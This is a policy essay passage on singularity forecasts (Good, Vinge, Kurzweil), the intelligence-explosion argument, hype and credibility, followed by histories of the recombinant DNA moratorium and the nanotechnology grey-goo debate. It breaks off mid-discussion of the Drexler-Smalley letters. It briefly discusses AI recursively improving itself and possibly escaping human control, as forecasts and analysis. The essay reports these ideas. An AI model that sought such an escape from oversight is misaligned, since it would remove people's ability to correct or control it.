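# Singularity claims, hype and credibility in AI safety policy

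## The singularity, hype and credibility

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it circulated among a few mathematicians, novelists and inventors, but its audience now includes governments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urged policymakers to prepare for a runaway acceleration of AI progress, "including at the highest levels of government leadership". Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's best-known researchers, and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Many people who make such forecasts also warn of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

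Officials usually cannot check a forecast like this themselves, so they have to judge the person making it in light of earlier forecasts, at least one of which clearly failed. Overstating a warning can make the next one harder to believe, but toning it down to sound respectable may mean that nobody acts on it.

### Three forecasters and their dates

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.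 Vinge (1993) quoted this forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, with seven years of the century left.

People who repeat Good's argument tend to leave out two parts of it, as the documentary maker James Barrat points out in a book excerpt, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also said it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1998, in a biographical note for an award ceremony, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines. Barrat found the note, which was never read aloud, among papers that Good's assistant had kept.

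Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. He told a 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The critic Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave a date range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also predicted that if the singularity were not coming, computer hardware would stop improving at its usual pace in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that the trend required. He was a fatalist about policy, arguing that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

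The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word "singularity" to a mass audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and set the singularity at 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how he arrived at 2045. Kurzweil put the computing power of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. By his extrapolation, the world would manufacture about that much computing power every year by the early 2030s, and a billion times as much by the mid-2040s. He placed the singularity at the second point because he thought the first would not yet be a profound enough change. AI Impacts could not see why a billionfold lead should be the threshold, and noted that he never compared expected progress in software with progress in hardware year by year.

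In Science Friday's radio interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates. He recalled that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second, but his 2005 figure was ten thousand times higher. He may have misspoken. If he didn't, the date does not depend much on the calculation.

As of December 2026, Good's deadline has passed without the machine he expected, Vinge's window has about four years left, and both of Kurzweil's dates are still in the future. One of Kurzweil's side predictions looks poor. He expected cheap table-top devices that use nanotechnology to make almost anything to arrive in the 2020s, but Chan and colleagues still consider them speculative. His date for human-level AI has held up better. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, who took the subject more seriously than most academics, wrote that he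 would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Chan and colleagues now think that even the possibility of fully automating AI research within a few years deserves serious attention.

### The intelligence-explosion argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into numbered premises, so that an opponent would have to choose one to deny. In slightly simplified form:

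1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Such an AI will be better than humans at designing AI, so it will design a better successor, which will design a better one again.
4. So there will be superintelligence, which Chalmers pictures as standing to the cleverest human roughly as that human stands to a mouse.

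The first step corresponds roughly to what AI companies call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Chalmers qualified every step with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention, so a government that stopped the research would not refute the argument. He thought the conclusion worth defending even if the first step took centuries and each later one decades. Dates such as 2030 or 2045 come from separate extrapolations, mostly of hardware, and one can accept the argument while rejecting all of them. A missed date is therefore evidence against the forecaster's timetable but only weak evidence against the argument.

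Critics have mostly disputed the third step. A better designer may face a harder design problem, so each generation may bring a smaller improvement than the last. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites AI researcher François Chollet, among others, for the view that diminishing returns or other basic constraints would prevent a sudden escape from human control.

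Economists have since expressed this dispute as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. In the simplest model, *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computer chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the size of the automated workforce. Each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the last. If *r* is 1, the workforce has also doubled, so the next doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 2, the workforce has quadrupled, so the next doubling takes half the time. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and the growth rate falls.

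Chan and colleagues report central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They call the data limited and the model stylised, and many things could slow progress. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on expensive chips. If those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the little evidence available suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) names data as another possible bottleneck. It also cites a survey in which experts gave a median 20% chance, and practised forecasters 8%, to a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective computing power by 2029.

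The third step is now partly an empirical question, which it was not for Good. AI companies report that AI already speeds up their own research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this as a weak version of the loop already running, but concedes that there is no agreed way to measure it. The evidence makes an explosion a serious possibility, but does not support claims that one will happen in a particular year.

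### What counts as hype

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks proper empirical or theoretical support. In everyday use, hype means promotion, but this definition also covers warnings. Predictions that AI will end disease or that it will end humanity are both claims about what the technology can do, so both need evidence.

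The definition compares a claim with the evidence available when the speaker made it. Error depends instead on how things turn out, and careful and wild forecasts can each prove right or wrong. Lying depends on what the speaker believes, whereas a person can hype sincerely. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) stresses that misleading language about AI has its effect whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding hype literacy to protect democracy* describes a further type, the founder who tells investors whatever story will raise money and doesn't much care whether it is true. Honest alarm means making a frightening claim that doesn't go beyond the evidence, and stating how uncertain it is.

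The strict test for hype, which demands reproducible experiments or mathematical proof, was designed for claims about how well existing systems perform. It is no use for forecasts of events that have never happened, because every possible forecast fails it. Suppose a researcher sincerely puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%. She is not lying, and events will not easily prove her wrong, because her forecast gives survival a 90% chance and nobody would be left to check it after an extinction. Under the strict test her estimate is hype, but so are a colleague's estimate of 0.1% and the flat assurance that there is nothing to worry about.

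A better test is how she presents the number. If she says that 10% is her own judgement, explains which steps of the argument drive it, mentions that informed colleagues give far lower estimates and says what would change her mind, she is expressing honest alarm without overstating her evidence, even if 10% turns out to be a bad estimate. If she tells a parliamentary committee that science has established a one-in-ten chance of extinction, she is presenting a judgement as a measurement, which is hype. A newspaper that shortens either statement to "AI will kill us all" adds hype of its own. The case is still awkward, because a bare figure sounds like a measurement even when the speaker has been careful about it.

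### Criti-hype and the uses of expectation

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology, but treats them as cause for fear rather than excitement. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises the idea as criticism that needs hype and feeds on it.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) shows how this can misdirect lawmakers. Emotion-recognition software does not reliably read emotions, but in 2021 the US senator Jeff Merkley expressed concern that it could help governments pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. A rule written to address that concern does little for people the software misjudges, and the warning itself lends support to the manufacturer's claim that the product works. VICE's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the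 same suspicion to talk of extinction, suggesting that people who say a technology could ruin everyone may have something to sell. Whether AI companies warn for commercial reasons is still disputed.

The charge of criti-hype holds only if the capability claim is inflated. With emotion recognition, critics could point to products that failed. With the most capable AI models, whether a claim is inflated can change quickly. In 2023 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take an expert seconds; Chan and colleagues now estimate that they can complete tasks that take an expert hours to days. A critic who dismissed claims about the longer tasks as marketing in 2023 would need to reassess them.

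The idea of criti-hype builds on the sociology of expectations, which studies the effects forecasts have before anyone knows whether they are true. A promising story attracts investors, their money attracts researchers, the research results attract journalists, and the coverage helps to raise more money. LaCroix and colleagues see this pattern at the start of the field, when John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop. Vagueness helps to keep the cycle going. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that a technology with a narrow purpose, such as insulin, has trouble recovering from failure, while one with open-ended uses can survive disappointment because its promoters can change what they promise. His term "deep hype" covers promises of civilisational change so far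 in the future that nobody can check them now. Fear can work in the same way as hope, since a threat also creates urgency and makes the people who claim to understand it important.

The term "deep hype" suits promises of a singularity with no date, but it fits Vinge's prediction badly because he said he would be surprised if the singularity came after a year he named. Belsunces Gonçalves works from the statements of AGI's promoters, so he can show how their promises attract money, but not that the promises are false.

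Defenders of the warnings reply that a claim can be useful to its speaker and still be correct. A company that builds flood walls profits from flood warnings, but that doesn't affect whether the river rises. Likewise, McCarthy's interest in funding didn't settle whether machines could think. People who play down a risk can have a motive too, because they often have investments to protect. Some warnings also bring the speaker no benefit. Good, for example, put his final statement on the subject in a note that no audience heard.

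A company's interest in a claim still matters when the company also supplies the evidence for it. Anthropic reports that the share of its research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% within a few months of 2026. Outsiders cannot easily check that figure, and much of the case for an intelligence explosion rests on similar figures. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work for the companies concerned, propose mandatory reporting to governments and independent auditors. People who distrust the companies' motives have at least as much reason to want these measures as people who trust them.

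### Credibility and policy uptake

Credibility is an audience's judgement that a speaker is competent and honest, so that the speaker's word counts as evidence. Competence is knowledge of a particular subject, and it often does not transfer to others. Someone who builds AI models may know a great deal about what those models will do next year but very little about how a legislature or a labour market will respond. Honesty includes being willing to report evidence against one's own claims, as well as not lying. Listeners can rarely observe competence or honesty directly, so they rely on the speaker's track record.

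Track records mislead in both directions. Good missed his date, but he had given it only a better than even chance, and one miss is little evidence about a forecaster who gives odds. Some warnings fail to come true because people heeded them, and the person who gave the useful warning then looks foolish. This is known as the preparedness paradox. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that fails to occur for a reason other than people heeding the warning. A whole subject can also have a reputation. Chalmers suspected that the speculative flavour of the singularity had put academics off, which left the discussion to internet forums and popular books, and this is unlikely to have made the subject look more respectable.

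Once people believe a claim, it can affect policy through policy uptake, the claim's path into government action. Uptake has several stages, and a claim that reaches one may not reach the next. *Attention* means hearings, meetings and headlines. *Official language* means the claim's terms appear in a government strategy or an international declaration. *Funding* pays for research or for a public body to study the problem. A *voluntary commitment* is a company's promise, which it can usually drop without penalty. *Binding law* creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce.

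A senator may quote a warning at a hearing and then vote against the bill, and a ministry may adopt the phrase "existential risk" without spending anything on it. Even binding law can fail to address the danger that people have in mind. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules for AI companies either do not adequately cover the companies' internal use of AI to build better AI, or do not specify what the companies should measure. A law that follows a warning may also have been passed for unrelated reasons.

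Five questions make it possible to compare episodes. Who spoke, and with what knowledge and interests? What did they predict, and by when? Could anyone have checked it, either then or later? What did they ask governments or companies to do? What did those bodies enact? In his 1993 paper, Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and anyone can check that prediction once the period ends. He suggested research on teams of people and computers, and expected laws against the technology to fail. His paper did not lead to any legislation.

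## Recombinant DNA: the research moratorium of 1974 and its rules

Unlike Vinge, the molecular biologists who raised an alarm about gene splicing in the early 1970s had invented the technique and could have done the experiments that worried them immediately. They asked for a pause in those experiments in July 1974, and by June 1976 the US government had issued detailed safety rules.

### What the inventors feared

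Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources, often different species. They cut it with restriction enzymes, which break the molecule at particular points. One, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it will join. A researcher can splice a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the plasmid and the foreign gene each time it divides. By October 1973 John Morrow, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had done this with frog DNA. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how their result raised the prospect of using bacteria to make drugs such as insulin.

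The choice of bacterium also made the work alarming. *E. coli* lives in the human intestine and can pass genes to other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course that she attended, telephoned Berg to object that the experiment might spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and Berg shelved the plan.

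There was little evidence for this danger. Several million people had received early polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, with no apparent change in their cancer rates, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. But nobody had yet studied those people thoroughly, and nobody knew how the virus's genes would behave inside a gut bacterium. Biologists also feared that they might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities that those bacteria lacked in nature.

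### The pause and the meeting

In June 1973 Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire, that he and Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. The participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The meeting's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to the Academy that researchers might eventually create new kinds of viruses with unpredictable effects, and suggested that it set up a study committee. *Science* published a version of the letter that September.

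The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1** would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already carry, or new combinations of resistance.
- **Type 2** would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

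For experiments that joined animal DNA to bacterial DNA, the 1974 letter "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" asked only that researchers think carefully first. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to appoint an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

The eleven signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Their alarm was sincere, but they wrote that it rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and accepted that a pause would delay or even end some worthwhile research. Some journalists were less restrained, and *Time* later headlined its story *Doomsday*. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records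 that all of them observed the moratorium. By contrast, the leading AI companies carried on when an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in AI training.

About 150 scientists from thirteen countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. On the second day Watson called for ending it without the elaborate restrictions one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, who had co-written the 1973 letter, asked what had changed in six months to make him abandon a movement he had helped start. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits that might follow an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the research. Fredrickson thought the panel strengthened the scientists' resolve to settle the matter themselves.

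The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement. Only four or five people opposed it in the final vote, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen objected that he had not seen the final wording. The next day, a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### Matching containment to risk

The statement by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, rests on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. Physical containment means equipment and procedures that keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment means using bacteria, plasmids and viruses that would struggle to survive or spread if they escaped. In outline, the scheme had four levels:

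| Level | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces a fine spray |
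| Moderate | Putting animal-virus DNA, or random fragments of mammalian DNA, into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Work that could produce a severe hazard, such as giving a virulent human pathogen more antibiotic resistance | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Some experiments were to be postponed even in laboratories with the strictest containment then available. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. Berg and colleagues called the classifications interim and expected to move experiments up or down as evidence came in. They also wrote that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

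The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and separate requirements for weakened organisms. The abstract of the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* describes them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. At first they bound only NIH laboratories and researchers the NIH funded. Other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from their own researchers, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The guidelines never became law. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but a company that funded its own research faced no such penalty.

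### Cambridge and Congress

Harvard was then planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a densely populated city. Some of its own biologists objected, and in June 1976 a local newspaper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", which a secretary showed to Mayor Alfred Vellucci. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) explains why he took up the issue so readily. Vellucci had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He also came from a neighborhood where people lived beside factories and had good reason to distrust assurances about what went down the drains.

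Vellucci treated safety as a matter of public health, over which American cities have broad powers, while the scientists at Asilomar had treated it as one for laboratories and the agencies that funded them. After heated hearings the city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, doctors and neighbourhood leaders. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions and health monitoring. The city then passed an ordinance that also banned P4 work. David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, complained to his university that the ordinance forbade experiments he could legally do under the NIH rules.

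The dispute had reached Washington by March 1977, when protesters disrupted a National Academy forum with chants of "we will not be cloned". The scientists had warned about germs, not about cloning people. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) reported a near-consensus that some federal law would eventually pass. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. According to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission of eleven members, six of them from outside biology.

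None of the bills became law because Congress was divided, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Some members wanted strong penalties, some trusted scientists to regulate themselves, and others preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Universities wanted a law that would override stricter local rules, but Kennedy's bill had no strong provision for this. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, Harvard withdrew its support when the override clause in the House version was weakened, and a subcommittee chairman asked one of the university's lobbyists to draft a replacement.

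The scientific case for a law was also weakening. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, had responded to the 1974 letter by stopping some of his own experiments and sending colleagues a sixteen-page argument for tighter restrictions. In April 1977 he wrote to Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, with the evidence for loosening them. That June, 137 participants in the latest Gordon Conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a polemic against regulation. The existing guidelines gave legislators another reason to wait. Fredrickson, who had issued them, argued that officials could revise guidelines more easily than a statute as the science changed.

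Officials revised the rules, though slowly. Participants at a 1977 conference at Falmouth concluded that there was no serious risk of K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, turning into a dangerous gut pathogen. Researchers also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so a bacterium was less likely to produce a harmful animal protein by accident. Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979 and eased the requirements for *E. coli* in particular. The NIH's advisory committee had meanwhile gained lay members, which Fredrickson at first doubted and later welcomed because it calmed the politics.

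### Was it a false alarm?

Watson came to believe that there had been no danger and that everyone should have got on with their experiments. The later record partly supports him, since the National Library of Medicine reports that three decades of research had not accidentally produced any new epidemic pathogen. Some reassuring evidence was already available in 1975, when two British scientists told the Asilomar meeting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson concedes that the debate moved too fast for people to absorb such findings.

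Because of the preparedness paradox, a clean record alone cannot settle the question. The Falmouth findings are better evidence because they concerned the bacterium itself, as is the continued absence of disasters after 1979, when researchers did the same kinds of work with fewer precautions. For ordinary experiments with K-12, then, the original fear was largely a false alarm. The record is much weaker evidence about dangerous pathogens and toxin genes, because researchers did not work with those freely. Watson also could not have known in 1975 how things would turn out. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, recalls him heckling at Asilomar that "we can't even measure the fucking risks!" If the risks could not be measured, he could not have shown that they were zero.

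His complaint about frightening the public is stronger. The scientists revised their views within about three years, but many other people did not. In 1981, a biotechnology company wanted to open a laboratory in Somerville, next to Cambridge. An alderman reminded its founders that scientists like them had been frightened five years earlier and asked, "how do you think it feels to people in Somerville?" The company gave up on the site. The 1974 letter was only one cause of the trouble, though. Cambridge had an old quarrel with Harvard, and left-wing biologists had been warning about genetic engineering since 1969.

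Defenders of the warning can point out that it did little to hold back research. The general pause lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment. Afterwards, some researchers had to wait for suitable laboratories or borrow space elsewhere, but the rules did not stop the new industry. Boyer's company, Genentech, avoided the strictest containment by building genes artificially instead of extracting them from human cells, and its scientists had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. Scientists in the field also kept most of their control over the rules.

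It is harder to show that the moratorium and its rules won the public's trust. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later remark that scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Compliance was also imperfect. In early 1977, researchers in San Francisco racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, and they kept working with the results for weeks after noticing the breach.

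### What Asilomar left out

Baltimore opened the 1975 meeting by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of gene splicing. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but he wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, and they did not invite him. An open letter from Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, told participants that they could not regulate the field wisely on their own and called for public involvement. The meeting never formally discussed the letter. The narrow agenda helped the participants agree on rules in three and a half days, and a broader one might have produced none, but the public had no part in deciding what to leave out.

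The discussion also left out money. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, less than four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the call for a pause. Cohen said he would not profit personally. Berg learned of the application shortly before Asilomar and worried that publicity would derail the safety discussion. Most participants did not know about the application. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich. The scientists' credibility depended partly on their audience not knowing about a financial interest.

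In February 2025 about 300 people, including lawyers, artists, activists and Indigenous representatives, met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. In Connecticut Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), the historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, called the original meeting a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many ways. Alex Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke in 1975, remembered scientists queuing for a payphone to tell colleagues about exciting new results, though the meeting was meant to be about danger. Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, thought it had been right for experts to meet and decide when so few people could do the work, but that researchers should no longer decide such things alone.

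*Taking responsibility*, a harsher article written for the anniversary, argues that self-regulation like Asilomar's may secure public acquiescence and scientific autonomy for a while, but has ultimately bred distrust. Scheffler's history of the Boston area suggests that public regulation, which the scientists of 1975 had tried to avoid, could be a remedy. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, chose Cambridge despite its strict ordinance, partly because the city had already been through a political fight over gene splicing and neighbouring towns had not. When the company applied to expand in 1982, no residents came to object. Promises of jobs and tax revenue had helped, and Vellucci had also changed his mind. By 2024, ninety communities in the area had their own rules.

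Participants in the 2025 meeting, which had no single danger to address, published 27 separate appeals instead of trying to agree on one set of rules. The appeals covered subjects from biological weapons to "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Some researchers had already called for a moratorium on making such organisms, which might evade normal immune defences. Cobb concluded that people need to debate a technology before it becomes commercial, because once large financial interests are involved it is too late to restrict it much.

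## Nanotechnology: self-replicating machines and the law of 2003

The public debate about nanotechnology took place when there were still very few products to sell. In 1986 K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then affiliated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about machines that nobody knew how to build. Unlike the biologists of 1974, Drexler could not test his fears in a laboratory, so he reasoned from the laws of physics and the example of living cells. Ray Kurzweil and other futurists drew on his ideas, and in 2003 Congress put a clause about superhuman AI into a law on nanotechnology.

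### Assemblers and grey goo

Today "nanotechnology" covers almost any work on structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. A strand of DNA is about 2.5 nanometres wide. Drexler used the word more narrowly, to mean building things with molecular assemblers, devices that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces his design, which looks like a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring in molecules, the arm fits them into place, and a tape supplies the instructions. With the right tape and enough chemicals and energy, an assembler could build a copy of itself.

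Drexler allowed a billion atoms for the whole machine and a working speed of a million atoms a second, so one copy takes 1,000 seconds, or about seventeen minutes. Bacteria in good conditions reproduce about as fast. Since every copy starts making copies too, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after *n* doublings there are 2ⁿ machines. If the machines consist mostly of carbon, each weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, which gives these totals:

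| Time | Doublings | Machines | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | About a milligram |
| About 18 hours | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | More than a tonne |
| About 38 hours | 138 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | More than the Earth |

The growth is alarming because it becomes visible so late. After ten hours the replicators would amount to a speck of dust, and little more than a day later the planet would be gone. Nothing real can grow like this for long, and Drexler acknowledged that assemblers would need materials and energy. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* objects that they would face the same limitation as bacteria, which have not covered the Earth. Drexler worried that engineered replicators might outcompete natural ones. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants, and tough "bacteria" that ate anything could turn the biosphere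 to dust in days. People who followed the subject named this scenario "grey goo".

Drexler thought that someone would develop assemblers whatever happened, and warned that runaway replicators would be too hard to stop if nobody had prepared. He therefore wanted the United States and its allies to do the research first, and proposed a defensive system that would work like an immune system for the biosphere. He also co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies.

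### Bill Joy, the campaigners and the prince

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000, brought the fear to a much larger audience. Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He traced his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines differ from earlier weapons because they can copy themselves, and that small groups could build them with knowledge alone. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement to give up certain research, which inspectors would verify and whistleblowers would help to enforce. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons.

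Joy was an expert in computers and admitted that he entered the argument as a generalist. In the early 1990s, physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules act as circuit components, had become practical. Joy concluded from this that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years", although a molecular switch is much simpler than a machine that builds other machines. The breakthrough had not happened when that period ended in 2020.

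Joy also reported that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, a figure that was not specific to nanotechnology. In a footnote, he added that Leslie thought the probability substantially higher for anyone who accepts an argument about how early in human history we are likely to be living. Joy wrote that Leslie had "studied this question", which made a philosopher's judgement sound like a research finding. Kurzweil, whose book had first alarmed Joy, opposed relinquishment. He told a congressional committee in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* that nanotechnology is not a single field that people can simply relinquish.

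Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) also took up the idea, with swarms of tiny evolving robots that attack people. In 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The proposal covered particles that companies could already make, so supporting it did not require believing in assemblers. Prince Charles, then heir to the British throne, also spoke out that year. According to Prost's *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies* (2006), he had been reading *Prey* and raised the possibility that grey goo would wipe out life on Earth. Prost is summarising, and "grey goo" may not be the prince's own phrase.

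### Promises, money and the break with Drexler

By then the American government had a large stake in the field. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a programme to fund and coordinate federal research. He spoke of storing the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube and of detecting tumours only a few cells across. Neither promise required an assembler, but both encouraged the belief that control over atoms would change everything.

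The New Atlantis (2004), an American journal sympathetic to Drexler, went further and argued that politicians thought they were funding his vision. It said that lawmakers who discussed the field's industrial potential did not have products such as stain-free trousers in mind. Yet Mark Modzelewski, an advocate for the industry, dismissed Drexler's ideas as "fantasies". The journal was guessing at what legislators thought, but the 2003 law gives the guess some support because it names self-replicating machines.

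Richard Smalley also credited *Engines of Creation*, which he read in 1991, with starting his interest in nanotechnology. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, molecules in which carbon atoms form a closed cage. He had campaigned for a national research programme for a decade. By 2001 he was arguing in *Scientific American* that assemblers could not exist. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, reports that Smalley also thought speculation about dangers threatened public support for the field. Drexler quoted him as urging that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away and that the NNI should go forward.

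Researchers had meanwhile dropped the original meaning of Drexler's word "nanotechnology" and applied it to all sorts of work. He complained about this and renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing". KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) described American policy as excluding molecular manufacturing. Fear for the budget is a plausible reason for that exclusion, and Smalley said as much in public. But he also believed the chemistry was wrong, and his interest in the funding does not show that he was mistaken.

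### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed four letters between Drexler and Smalley on 1 December 2003. They began with two objections Smalley had raised in 2001, which he called the problems of fat fingers and sticky fingers. He argued that many atoms move during a chemical reaction, so an assembler that controlled each of them would need many tiny manipulators. Because the manipulators would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit around the reaction. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the manipulator and stay there. The Foresight Institute, Drexler's organisation, quotes Smalley's conclusion that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers".

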